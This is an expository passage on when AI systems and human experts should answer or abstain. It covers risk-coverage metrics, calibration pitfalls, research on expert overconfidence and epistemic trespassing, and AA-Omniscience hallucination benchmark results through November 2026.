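The scores in the table change with the penalty, but the behaviour behind them can be described without one. Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define both with a selection function g(x), which in the simplest case is 1 when the system answers question x and 0 when it abstains:

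coverage φ = E[g(x)]

risk R = E[ℓ(x) × g(x)] / φ

E stands for the average over all questions, and ℓ(x) is 1 if the answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. On a test of N questions, coverage is the fraction of questions the system answers, and risk is the fraction of those answers that are wrong.

Lowering the confidence cut-off from 1 to 0 takes a system from silence to answering everything. Plotting risk against coverage along the way gives the risk-coverage curve. Model A has three points on it:

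| Questions answered | Coverage | Wrong answers given | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surest 50 | 50% | 5 | 10% |
| Surest 80 | 80% | 17 | 21% |
| All 100 | 100% | 33 | 33% |

The curve slopes upwards because each new group is less reliable than the one before. B has a single point, at 100% coverage and 33% risk. If B withheld answers at random, its expected risk would stay at 33%, so its curve would be flat.

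Zhang and colleagues give a formula that shows where a reduction in risk comes from. At coverage c:

r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

Here r₀ is the error rate when the model answers everything. G_ans is the net number of answers that the method corrects, divided by the number of questions it answers. G_dis is the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong. When A withholds its weakest 20 answers, 16 of them are wrong, so G_dis is 0.8. Withholding doesn't change any answers, so G_ans is 0, and the risk is 0.33/0.8 − 0.25 × 0.8, or 21%. If B withholds 20 answers at random, G_dis is about 0.33 and the risk stays at 33%.

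Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, show how much the choice of confidence measure can matter. They trained a network to label photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, and ranked its answers in two ways. The first ranking used the network's highest output score. The second used how much the output varied across several runs, each with random parts of the network switched off. When the cut-offs were set so that the network answered 60% of cases, its error rate on those cases was 10% with the first ranking and more than 20% with the second.

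Evaluators often reduce the curve to one number, the area under it (AURC), where lower is better:

AURC = ∫₀¹ r(c) dc

The area is about 0.15 for A, if its risk stays at 10% when coverage is below half, and 0.33 for B. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets the area as a system's expected risk when its target coverage is picked uniformly at random. Few developers choose coverage that way. A company whose chatbot must answer at least 80% of questions doesn't need to know how it performs at 10% coverage, so *Knowing When Not to Answer* also reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage.

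The area also gives great weight to mistakes at the very top of the ranking. If the answer in which a model is most confident is wrong, it counts in the risk at every level of coverage, including the lowest, where it is the only answer given and the risk is 100%. On a test of 100 questions, moving one error from 50th place to first multiplies its contribution to the area by about seven. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes counting wrong answers as a share of all questions instead of only those answered. The same move then roughly doubles the error's contribution. The area under this new curve also has a simple formula, where a is the accuracy when the model answers everything:

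AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

A perfect ranking would reduce the first term to zero, but the second stays above zero as long as the model makes any errors. A scores 0.096 and B scores 0.165. A perfect ranking would lower both scores to about 0.054, because A and B have the same error rate.

### When nobody knows the cost of an error

Chow's rule is simple to apply once someone has set L, but there is rarely a good way to set it. OpenAI's preprint says that the ideal penalty might reflect likely real-world harm, but calls this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. The harm also depends on what a user would do without an answer. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of a self-driving system that hands control back to the driver when in doubt. It is hard to say how many needless handovers are as bad as one steering error.

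Their alternative is to choose an acceptable error rate and answer as many cases as possible within it. The method needs a trained model, a confidence score and labelled examples that the model wasn't trained on. It sorts the examples by confidence and searches for the lowest cut-off that keeps errors within the acceptable rate. At each step, it counts the errors above the cut-off and calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. If that upper limit exceeds the acceptable rate, the method raises the cut-off. Otherwise, it lowers it.

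The upper limit matters because a model can do well on a small test by luck. Model A made 5 errors in its 50 highest-confidence answers, an error rate of 10%. If its true error rate were 20%, it would still make 5 errors or fewer almost 5% of the time. So the test shows, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about 20%. A developer who had promised an error rate of at most 10% would need a stricter cut-off and a larger test.

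Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, using about 5,000 examples to set the cut-off. Their network labelled 93.5% of the pictures correctly when it had to answer every time. For a target risk of 1%, with a failure probability of one in a thousand, the system answered 79% of new pictures and got 0.9% of those wrong. For a target of 2%, it answered 85%.

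The method uses only the order of the confidence scores, so it suits models that rank their answers well but are poorly calibrated. It can't do much without a decent ranking. B's confidence is the same for every answer, so no cut-off will bring its risk below 33%. The guarantee also assumes that new questions come from the same source as the labelled examples, which is more plausible for an image classifier than for a chatbot that takes questions from anyone.

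El-Yaniv and Wiener studied when a system can answer some cases with zero risk of error. In their setting, one rule in a known list gives the right label in every case. The system keeps all the rules that fit its training examples and answers only when they all agree. The correct rule is always among those it keeps, so it never makes a mistake. If the list is finite, the guaranteed upper limit on the share of cases it declines shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. If the list is infinite, a system that must never err sometimes has to decline everything, even when the rules are just the straight lines that could separate two classes. A broad-knowledge system doesn't have a list of rules known to contain a perfect one, so its developers have to accept some risk if it is to answer at all.

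### How a good calibration figure can mislead

The first difficulty is that the ECE depends on how answers are grouped into bins. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 90% confidence and another 50 with 50% confidence, and gets 35 right in each group. Its confidence is 20 points too high for the first group and 20 points too low for the second. With a separate bin for each group, the ECE is 0.2. With all 100 answers in one bin, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 70%, so the ECE is 0.

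Very small bins cause the reverse problem. If each of model B's answers has its own bin, the accuracy in each bin is either 0% or 100%, which is always far from 67%. The ECE is then 0.44, even though the model is perfectly calibrated. Evaluators can divide the confidence scale into equal intervals, some of which may hold very few answers, or put an equal number of answers in each bin, as Hao and colleagues did. Neither choice is right for every test, and ECEs from two papers are comparable only if both used similar bins and similar numbers of questions.

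A change in the mix of questions can do more harm. Suppose that half of A's 50 surest answers are about history and half about law, and that it gets all 25 history questions right but only 20 of the 25 law questions. Its 90% confidence matches its accuracy across all 50, but for someone who asks only about law, it is right 80% of the time. At an error penalty of 5, the threshold for answering is about 0.83. A's confidence is above that, so it would answer all 25 law questions and lose 5 points.

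Dawid's theorem suggests a stricter test than overall calibration. His ideal forecaster expects to be calibrated on any selection of days, provided each day is selected before its outcome is known. A forecaster who always quotes the long-run frequency of rain is calibrated overall, but may not be on days that follow a rainy day if wet weather tends to last. For a language model, the obvious way to apply this test is to group questions by field, difficulty and how often the subject appears in print.

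Moon's experiments with small open models show how the mix of questions can affect a threshold's performance. Moon asked each model to judge whether its own answer was correct, calibrated the resulting probability, and withheld the answer if that probability was below a threshold t. Moon compared this with an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". When Moon calibrated on the test questions themselves, the threshold was clearly better than the instruction at t = 0.5, but its advantage at t = 0.75 was uncertain. When Moon instead calibrated on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested on PopQA, which includes questions about both well-known and obscure subjects, the threshold did worse than the instruction at t = 0.75.

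*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is the best rule only if the estimated probabilities are correct. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, which worked better on remote-sensing images. A broad-knowledge system could likewise have a separate threshold for each field, but its developers would need enough labelled questions in every field to set them.

Finally, a calibrated system may still get most questions wrong. Suppose model D gets 10 of the 100 questions right and gives every answer 10% confidence. Its ECE is 0, and its Brier score is 0.09, which is better than A's 0.149. The Brier score works well for comparing weather forecasters because they all predict the same events. Here each model predicts its own success, which is easy in D's case because it nearly always fails. D's low confidence is still useful as a warning to look elsewhere. But at an error penalty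 of 1, A answers 80 questions and scores 46 points, while D should answer none and scores 0.

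## Human experts inside and outside their field

People usually judge a machine's advice against a human expert's. That comparison assumes experts know where their own knowledge ends, which people have long doubted.

In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates tells the court trying him how he went round Athens testing people with a reputation for wisdom. He found that the craftsmen did know many fine things that he didn't. But because each was good at his craft, he also thought himself very wise about other important matters, and this folly obscured his wisdom. Socrates asked himself whether he would rather have both their knowledge and their folly or neither, and he chose neither.

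That was a reasonable choice for a philosopher, but an Athenian who needed shoes still had to go to a shoemaker. A shoemaker with foolish views on war can still give good advice about shoes. The customer needs to know how often the expert is right about this kind of question, and whether the expert will admit it when the question is too hard.

### When experts know their limits

Weather forecasters are the best-known example of experts whose stated probabilities match how often events happen. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Can Weather Forecasters Formulate Reliable Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature?*, compared four years of rain forecasts from Chicago with the weather that followed. When the forecasters gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained close to 30% of the time, and their other probabilities matched about as well.

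Physicians did much worse in a similar test. In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 1981), doctors estimated the chance of pneumonia in about 1,500 patients who came to a clinic with a cough. Chest X-rays then showed who had it. When doctors put the chance at nearly 90%, fewer than one in five patients had pneumonia.

Caution may explain part of that gap, since missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering a needless X-ray. But a cautious doctor can order the X-ray when the probability of pneumonia is 10% without reporting it as 90%. Caution should lower the threshold for acting rather than raise the stated probability, because an inflated probability misleads anyone who uses it for a different decision.

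Doctors can also fail to notice that a case is hard. Meyer, Payne and colleagues (2013), in *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests*, gave 118 physicians four written cases, two easier and two harder. The physicians diagnosed 55% of the easier cases correctly but only 6% of the harder ones. Their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 on a ten-point scale, so it gave little warning of the drop in accuracy. More confident doctors asked for fewer further tests, so those whose confidence was misplaced also lost a chance to find their mistake. Written cases are an imperfect test, because a doctor can't examine the patient or wait a day to see what changes.

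Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein studied skilled decisions by people such as fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agree on when an expert's intuition deserves trust. The environment must be regular enough for some signs to predict what happens next, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those signs through practice and good feedback. A regular environment can still be uncertain, as in poker, where a player can't know the next card but can learn the odds. In an irregular environment, such as the market for individual shares, years of experience may make people more confident without making them more accurate.

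Rain forecasting meets both conditions. The forecaster states a probability and learns the next day whether it rained. A doctor who sends a coughing patient home may never learn what the patient had, and without that feedback can't correct their judgment. This would explain the difference between the two professions without supposing that forecasters are humbler.

Kahneman and Klein add that professionals may have skill at some tasks and none at others, and that their confidence is a poor guide to which is which. So a job title doesn't show that someone is skilled at every task in their field. A doctor may be excellent at recognising a rash but poor at estimating how long a patient will live.

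### Passing judgement in someone else's field

Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes, one for chemistry and one for his campaign against nuclear weapons, and later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers tested the claim and found no such benefits, he accused them of fraud and careless science. Ballantyne (2018) uses him in *Epistemic Trespassing* as the leading example of an expert in one field who passes judgement in another where he lacks competence.

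Ballantyne defines a field by a set of questions, which may be much narrower than a university department. An expert in it has enough relevant evidence to answer those questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. Experts can still be wrong, and Ballantyne counts Newton as an expert on the physics of his day although many of his views were mistaken. Experts also don't need to have every answer, but they are well placed to see which questions in their field are still open. A trespasser lacks the evidence or the skill, and so is badly placed to see what is missing.

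Trespassers can also harm others. Bystanders may believe them, and the real experts have to spend time refuting them. In Pauling's case, the makers of vitamin C tablets paid for his campaign and profited greatly from it. Ballantyne objects to confident opinions on questions beyond a person's competence, not to looking into those questions, so an outsider who says "I've read a little about this, but I can't judge it" is not doing anything wrong.

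It is often hard to say whose field a question belongs to. Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" if answering it takes evidence or skills from two or more fields. Explaining the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, for example, takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography, so a specialist in any one of them is partly an outsider. Specialists can learn the other field, as the philosopher Al Mele did when neuroscientists began to claim that free will is an illusion, but few people do. Everyday questions can be hybridized too. Someone deciding whether to retire early because of an illness needs to know about the illness, the pension rules and the tax. No single expert covers all three, which is one reason to take a broad adviser seriously if it is reliable in each area.

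Ballantyne's critics think he is too hard on outsiders. In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith asks who gave particular groups property rights to particular questions. He also complains that Ballantyne considers excuses for trespassing but not whether it might do some good. This is a fair point about research, where an outsider's wrong idea can be useful if specialists then test it, but it is weaker for advice, because a patient who is given a wrong idea has nobody to test it.

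Levy and Varley take a middle position in *Mind the guardrails*. They argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers think, but that a justified trespasser must also have a good sense of how and to whom to defer. This means taking the specialists' opinions and the shape of their debates very seriously. By that standard, Pauling's worst mistake came after the trials, when he treated the medical researchers' results as misconduct instead of evidence.

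Pauling is one case, and philosophers pick their cases to make a point, but psychologists have tested ordinary people by asking them about things that don't exist. *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2015) uses the word "overclaiming" for professing to know an invented term. In one of its experiments, described in more detail in the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then of 15 financial terms. Three of the terms, "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit", were made up. The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know about the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew.

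The pattern persisted even when people were warned that some terms would be fake. To test whether feeling knowledgeable causes overclaiming, the psychologists gave some people an easy quiz on famous American cities, others a quiz on very obscure places, and the rest no quiz. The easy quiz left people thinking they knew more about geography, and they were more likely than the others to claim knowledge of places that don't exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon.

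This resembles Socrates's complaint, except that he said skill at a craft made people overconfident about everything else. In the experiments, people who felt knowledgeable about a subject overclaimed within that subject. For example, people who felt strong in biology claimed to know invented biological terms. The studies don't show this confidence extending to finance or philosophy.

The same psychologists later separated feeling expert from being expert. In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) pooled 17 studies and found that the more people really knew about a topic, the less they overclaimed. The effect was modest, and strongest among people who also thought of themselves as experts. Knowledgeable people also judged the terms more automatically, while less knowledgeable people tended to deliberate and may have talked themselves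 into recognising a fake. An expert who has never come across "fixed-rate deduction" can reasonably conclude that it probably isn't a real term, but a beginner can't, because so many real terms are unfamiliar to them too.

### How much the boundary of a field matters

Being a specialist hardly helps with some questions. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected tens of thousands of probability forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. They forecast events inside and outside their speciality, such as whether a government would fall or a country's debt would grow. Specialists were not reliably more accurate than experts from other areas who followed the subject through the news. Students who had only read short briefings did clearly worse than both groups, so some knowledge was useful, but the benefit levelled off quickly. Experts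 who explained everything with one big idea did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own speciality.

Political forecasting fails Kahneman and Klein's test because the environment is irregular and feedback comes years later, if at all. Specialists in such a field may know a great deal without being able to predict what will happen in it. Anyone deciding whether to consult one should therefore ask whether the question calls for a known fact or a forecast.

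Specialists have a large advantage on questions whose answers are already known. Rein and colleagues (2024) had experts write 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry for a test called GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A). *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the human results. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in retrospect. Highly skilled non-experts got 34%, even though they averaged more than half an hour per question and could search the web freely.

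Each question had four options, so blind guessing would score 25%. If each person either knew an answer or guessed at random, the experts knew about 53% of the answers and the non-experts about 12%. The real figures probably differ, because people can often rule out one or two options. Still, half an hour of searching did not make clever non-experts perform like experts, which is a reason to doubt that web search alone would do so for a chatbot.

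Developers now mostly report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions chosen because both expert checkers answered them correctly and most non-experts got them wrong. This selection guarantees a gap between experts and non-experts, so only scores on the full GPQA set fairly measure the gap.

### The same questions put to experts and models

GPQA measures what people know but provides little evidence of whether they can tell when a question is beyond their knowledge. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested both by giving human experts and 15 language models the same questions and rating scales. Its 405 questions are about the outcomes of real experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, taken from papers published after March 2025, when the models' training data had supposedly ended. In one experiment, researchers put out apple pieces and puzzle boxes for two species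 of capuchin monkey, and respondents must predict which species will be more tolerant and better at solving the puzzles.

For each question, people and models gave a prediction and rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were, how hard the question was, and how feasible it was to answer without running the experiment. About three quarters of the experts had doctorates. Some may have answered questions outside their field. Sehwag and colleagues say that they matched the questions closely to the experts' specialities, but their list of respondents' backgrounds includes zoology for quantum physics and educational technology for polymer chemistry.

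The table gives the share of right answers, with average confidence in brackets, for the experts and three of the models:

| | All questions | Multiple choice | Free-form | Numerical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 20% (3.0) | 27% (3.3) | 22% (3.1) | 9% (2.3) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25% (4.4) | 36% (4.4) | 22% (4.6) | 13% (4.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23% (3.3) | 34% (3.8) | 18% (3.7) | 14% (2.2) |
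| GPT-5.2 | 21% (3.6) | 29% (4.0) | 17% (3.8) | 13% (2.8) |

The best models were as accurate as the experts or slightly more so, though with only 405 questions, Gemini's five-point lead could be partly luck. Both the models and the experts scored poorly. The multiple-choice questions had three or four options, so random guessing would have matched the experts. The experts did worst in chemistry, where they got only 9% of the questions right, compared with 23% in biology and 26% in physics. Gemini did no better than the experts in physics.

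The experts were much better than the models at judging which questions they could answer. They got about 5% right when they rated an outcome impossible to predict without the experiment and about 80% right when they rated it very feasible. The models got roughly 20% right whatever feasibility rating they gave. Sehwag and colleagues call this calibration, but they measured discrimination, because a rating of 4 out of 5 isn't a probability that can be compared with how often the answers were right.

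One expert was asked for a ratio describing how the number of protons varies between collisions of gold nuclei in a particle accelerator. The expert knew that an earlier run of the same experiment had found about 0.4, predicted 0.4 again and rated the question very feasible. The accepted range was 0.25 to 0.40. Another question asked for the average time of a fast electrical process in a coated electrode, which turned out to be 0.0022 seconds. The sensible answer to that question is that someone has to measure it.

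The experts gave only 82 right answers in total, so even if all of them were on the questions rated most feasible, the 80% figure covers no more than about 100 questions. The comparison also wasn't quite equal. The models had no web search, but that expert's reply cites figures in earlier papers, which suggests that experts could look things up.

The models' ratings were also somewhat informative. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were much less confident about numerical questions, which they usually got wrong, than about multiple-choice ones, so they could at least recognise a type of question they were likely to get wrong. The experts showed the same pattern. Gemini 3 Pro's confidence hardly differed between the two types. All the models in the study have newer successors, and the result may not hold for them.

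Background notes from specialists raised the models' accuracy by about three points on average and the experts' by less than one, perhaps because the experts already knew most of what the notes contained. Most models did worse with notes they had written themselves than with no notes.

The most useful result may be that the models' accuracy rose with the experts' feasibility ratings but not with the models' own. So an expert who can't predict an outcome better than the model can still help decide when the model's prediction is worth considering.

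### What the alternative source is worth

If the experts are right 20% of the time and the model 25%, it may seem that people should ask the model. Whether they should depends on what else they could do and how much a mistake would cost. The argument for judging a machine against the user's alternative has four premises:

1. Advice is worth the difference it makes, so the value of an answer is the result with it minus the result without it.
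2. Acting on a right answer gains 1 point, acting on a wrong one loses L points, and doing nothing scores 0, whoever gave the answer.
3. If the system abstains, the user asks another source, which is free to consult, always answers and is right with probability q.
4. The user acts on whatever answer they get.

Let p be the chance that the system's answer is right. Answering is then worth p − (1 − p)L, and abstaining is worth q − (1 − q)L, because the user will act on the other source's answer instead. The difference is:

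[p − (1 − p)L] − [q − (1 − q)L] = (p − q)(1 + L)

This is positive exactly when p > q, so the system should answer when it is more likely to be right than the other source. The error penalty does not affect this choice, because the user will act on somebody's answer either way. If the user would do nothing instead, abstaining is worth 0 and the threshold goes back to L/(1 + L), which is Chow's rule.

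Suppose that L = 3 and q = 0.5, as it might be for a parent who wants to know a dose and whose neighbour is right half the time. The scores are:

| System's chance of being right | System answers | Parent asks the neighbour | Parent does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −1.4 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 60% | −0.6 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.2 | −1.0 | 0 |

The system should abstain at 40% and answer at 80%, whether the parent would otherwise ask the neighbour or wait. Between 50% and 75%, the right choice depends on which of these the parent would do. At 60%, for example, the system should answer a parent who would ask the neighbour but abstain for one who would wait.

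But the score for answering at 60% is still negative. The system's advice is less harmful than the neighbour's, but the parent would do better to take neither, so the system should persuade the parent not to act on a guess if it can. For users who would consult the other source only when it is worth consulting, the threshold is therefore the larger of q and L/(1 + L), which is 75% here.

A good alternative raises the threshold for answering. If a parent can easily ring a paediatrician who is right 90% of the time, a system that is 80% sure should tell the parent to ring. Answering would score 0.2, while the paediatrician's advice would score 0.6. Under Chow's rule, the system would answer, because the rule gives the alternative a value of 0.

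Experts are seldom free, however. If consulting the other source costs k points, the condition for answering becomes:

p > q − k / (1 + L)

A deduction of 0.4 points lowers the threshold from the paediatrician's 90% to 80%. The threshold might be much lower for someone who would have to wait three weeks or pay a week's wages. The same system's answer to the same question can therefore be worth giving to one person but not to another.

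The third premise assumes that the other source always answers, which undervalues an expert who knows when not to answer. Suppose an expert answers half of all questions correctly and 10% incorrectly, and declines the other 40%, after which the user does nothing. At L = 3, that expert is worth 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.2 points per question. A system without that skill has to be at least 80% sure of its answer to match this. The neighbour, who is also right half the time but wrong the other half, is worth −1 point per question, so the system needs to be only 50% sure to match the neighbour.

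At L = 3, the model's higher average score on SciPredict doesn't make it a better adviser than the experts. A model that is right 25% of the time and can't tell which of its answers are good loses an average of 2 points per answer, so it should decline every question. The experts would lose even more by answering everything, but if they answered only the questions they rated most feasible, at 80% accuracy, they would gain an average of 0.2 points per answer.

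To apply the argument, a developer needs to know q, which depends on the user as well as the question. A chatbot usually can't tell whether the person asking has a doctor in the family. It could ask, or assume a typical value of q for each kind of question, but that value will be too low for some people and too high for others.

### Objections to the comparison

A single number for the alternative leaves out what human experts do when they get stuck. A family doctor who doesn't recognise a rash can send the patient to a dermatologist, with notes on what they have ruled out. The first doctor's chance of being right may be only 50%, but the patient's chance of ending up with a right answer is higher, and q should be that higher figure. The objection makes the standard for machines stricter but doesn't overturn the argument, and it gives developers a reason to build systems that make good referrals.

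Experts are also accountable. A doctor can lose a licence and an accountant can face a claim for damages, which gives them a reason to decline work they can't do. Their accuracy will already reflect some of this. But compensation also reduces the client's loss from a wrong answer, so the second premise, that a mistake is equally harmful whoever made it, no longer holds. Suppose a wrong answer loses 3 points if it comes from the machine but only 2 if it comes from a professional, because the professional's insurance pays for part of the harm. If the professional is right half the time, the machine has to be right at least 62.5% of the time to be worth asking, instead of 50%.

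People can often guess a human expert's limits from their job title. If someone asks a paediatrician about inheritance tax, both know that the answer is only an opinion. A broad-knowledge system has no such title and may answer questions about child health and tax equally fluently, so users depend on it to say where its knowledge is limited. Even for humans, though, titles are only a rough guide. Pauling's two Nobel Prizes were not evidence of expertise on vitamin C, and Ballantyne points out that calling someone an expert in a whole discipline usually describes their social standing rather than what they can reliably judge.

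The last objection is that a single model can mislead many people at once. Suppose that 1,000 people ask the same question, and that every adviser has a 60% chance of being right. If they ask 1,000 different people who make mistakes independently, about 400 will get a wrong answer. If they all ask one model that gives everyone the same answer, either nobody is misled or all 1,000 are. The average is 400 in both cases, so the expected score is the same if every mistake does equal harm. But the single model does worse on average when harm grows faster than the number of mistakes, as it would if everyone stopped taking the same medicine or rushed to buy the same one.

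One advantage of a shared mistake is that the developer can correct it for everyone at once, while 400 separate advisers would each have to correct their own. But somebody has to notice it first. People normally catch a bad answer by asking someone else and getting a different one, and that doesn't work if the second person looked it up with the same model.

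## Whether broad knowledge is reliable in every field

A language model has no job title to show where its knowledge is limited, so anyone who trusts it in every field needs some other reason. The usual one is its breadth. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system learned from text on every field.
2. It scores well on average on questions from many fields.
3. A system that learned from every field and scores well on average is reliable in each field.
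4. Therefore, people can trust its answers in any field.

The first premise is roughly true, but the amount of text varies widely by topic. Thousands of pages give the usual dose of a common painkiller, while only a few may cover a small country's rules on inheritance tax. The second premise is true of many current models, at least on examination questions. The third is the weak one, because a model can do well on average and still do very badly in one field.

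Suppose a model's average accuracy on a test is a, and one field supplies a share w of the questions. The model could be right on every question outside that field, so its accuracy within the field could be as low as:

(a − (1 − w)) / w

or zero, if this is negative. With six fields of equal size and an average of 90%, the model could be right on only 40% of the questions in one of them. With an average of 80%, it could get a whole field wrong. If the test covers 42 topics of equal size, the average has to exceed about 97.6% before it guarantees even one right answer in every topic.

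Real models are rarely that lopsided, and a model that does better than other models in one field often does better than them in others. But if every model is poor in a field, even the best one still gives poor advice on it.

A better defence of breadth is that a system's weakness in some fields does little harm if it declines the questions it can't answer. Testing this requires questions from many fields and a score that distinguishes a wrong answer from "I don't know".

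### AA-Omniscience and its three measures

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, describe a test of this kind in *AA-Omniscience*. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics.

A program that used OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then reworded or discarded the ambiguous ones. In one draft, the question was which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. More than one case has, so the final version specified a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The team also tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure they were hard.

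The models answer from memory, without search, and their instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, so "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

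Suppose a model gives c correct, p partly correct and i incorrect replies and declines d questions, out of n in total. The three measures are:

accuracy = c / n

net score = 100 × (c − i) / n

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + d)

The net score runs from −100 to 100 and corresponds to an error penalty of 1, so answering raises the expected score when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model failed to get right. It is the share of those questions on which the model made a false claim instead of declining or giving a partial answer. It differs from risk, which is the share of the model's answers that are wrong.

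The table below shows how far these can diverge. The results for the first two models come from the original test in November 2025. Those for the other two come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which gives the standings on a revised version of the test as of 1 November 2026. Some figures are calculated from the published ones, and rows may not add up exactly because of rounding. The last column excludes partly correct replies.

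| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 | 7% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 were both wrong more often than right when they gave a definite answer, although Haiku looks far more trustworthy because its hallucination rate was less than a third of GPT-5's. Haiku abstained often, but it knew so little that it still gave more wrong answers than right ones. A user who has just received an answer needs to know how often the model's definite answers are wrong, which the test doesn't report.

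The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines the other 20. Its rate is 50%, because it gave wrong answers to 20 of the 40 questions it didn't get right. If it then learns the answers to 10 of the questions it used to decline, it still gives 20 wrong answers, but out of only 30 questions it didn't get right, so its rate rises to 67%.

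### The standings in November 2026

A different model led on each measure. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

Fable is the most accurate model, but it can still guess on most of what it doesn't know. Out of 100 questions, it gets 68 right. Its net score is 46, so it gets 68 − 46 = 22 wrong and declines or partly answers the other 10. That means it gives wrong answers to 22 of the 32 questions it doesn't get right, or about 69%. Some of those 22 may be errors it learned from its training text rather than guesses, but a user can't tell the difference.

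Out of every 100 questions, Carbon gets about 9 fewer right than Fable and about 17 fewer wrong. Fable is therefore the better choice only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one. If a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong answer lost 3, Fable would score 2 points on 100 questions and Carbon would score more than 40.

Press reports have mixed up these measures. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but Argon's rate is lower. Argon's restraint also limits its correct answers. Its net score is no higher than Fable's 46, so it can't have answered more than about half of the questions correctly. Tom's Hardware also takes Carbon's score of 54 as a sign that even the best models are far from consistently reliable at recalling facts. That is true of how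 many questions Carbon can answer, but only about 7% of its definite answers were wrong. It lost many more of the possible 100 points to abstentions and partial answers than to errors.

A year earlier, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and a program that declined every question would have come fourth with zero. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then scored 13, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported four positive scores among 40 models. The rise from 4.8 to 54 probably understates the progress, because the revised test leaves out questions that had become too easy. The revised test has 3,000 questions, half the original number, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

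Developers made this progress at different paces. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of AI, gives hallucination rates on the original test for 26 models, ranging from 22% for a version of Grok 4.20 to 94% for a small open model from OpenAI. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 had a rate of 89%. The order at the top also changes quickly. By late November 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom.

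General ability was a poor predictor of these results in 2025. Jackson and colleagues found that some models that scored well on the company's index of overall ability, such as MiniMax M2, had poor net scores, while the older Llama 3.1 405B did well. Larger open models tended to know more facts, but they weren't consistently better at declining to answer. This further weakens the argument from breadth, because a good average on other tests may not predict even the average on this one.

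### How the order changes from field to field

In the original test, no model led in all six domains. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in the science domain but sixteenth overall. In spring 2026, Stanford HAI also found that some models did well in technical fields such as software engineering but were weaker elsewhere.

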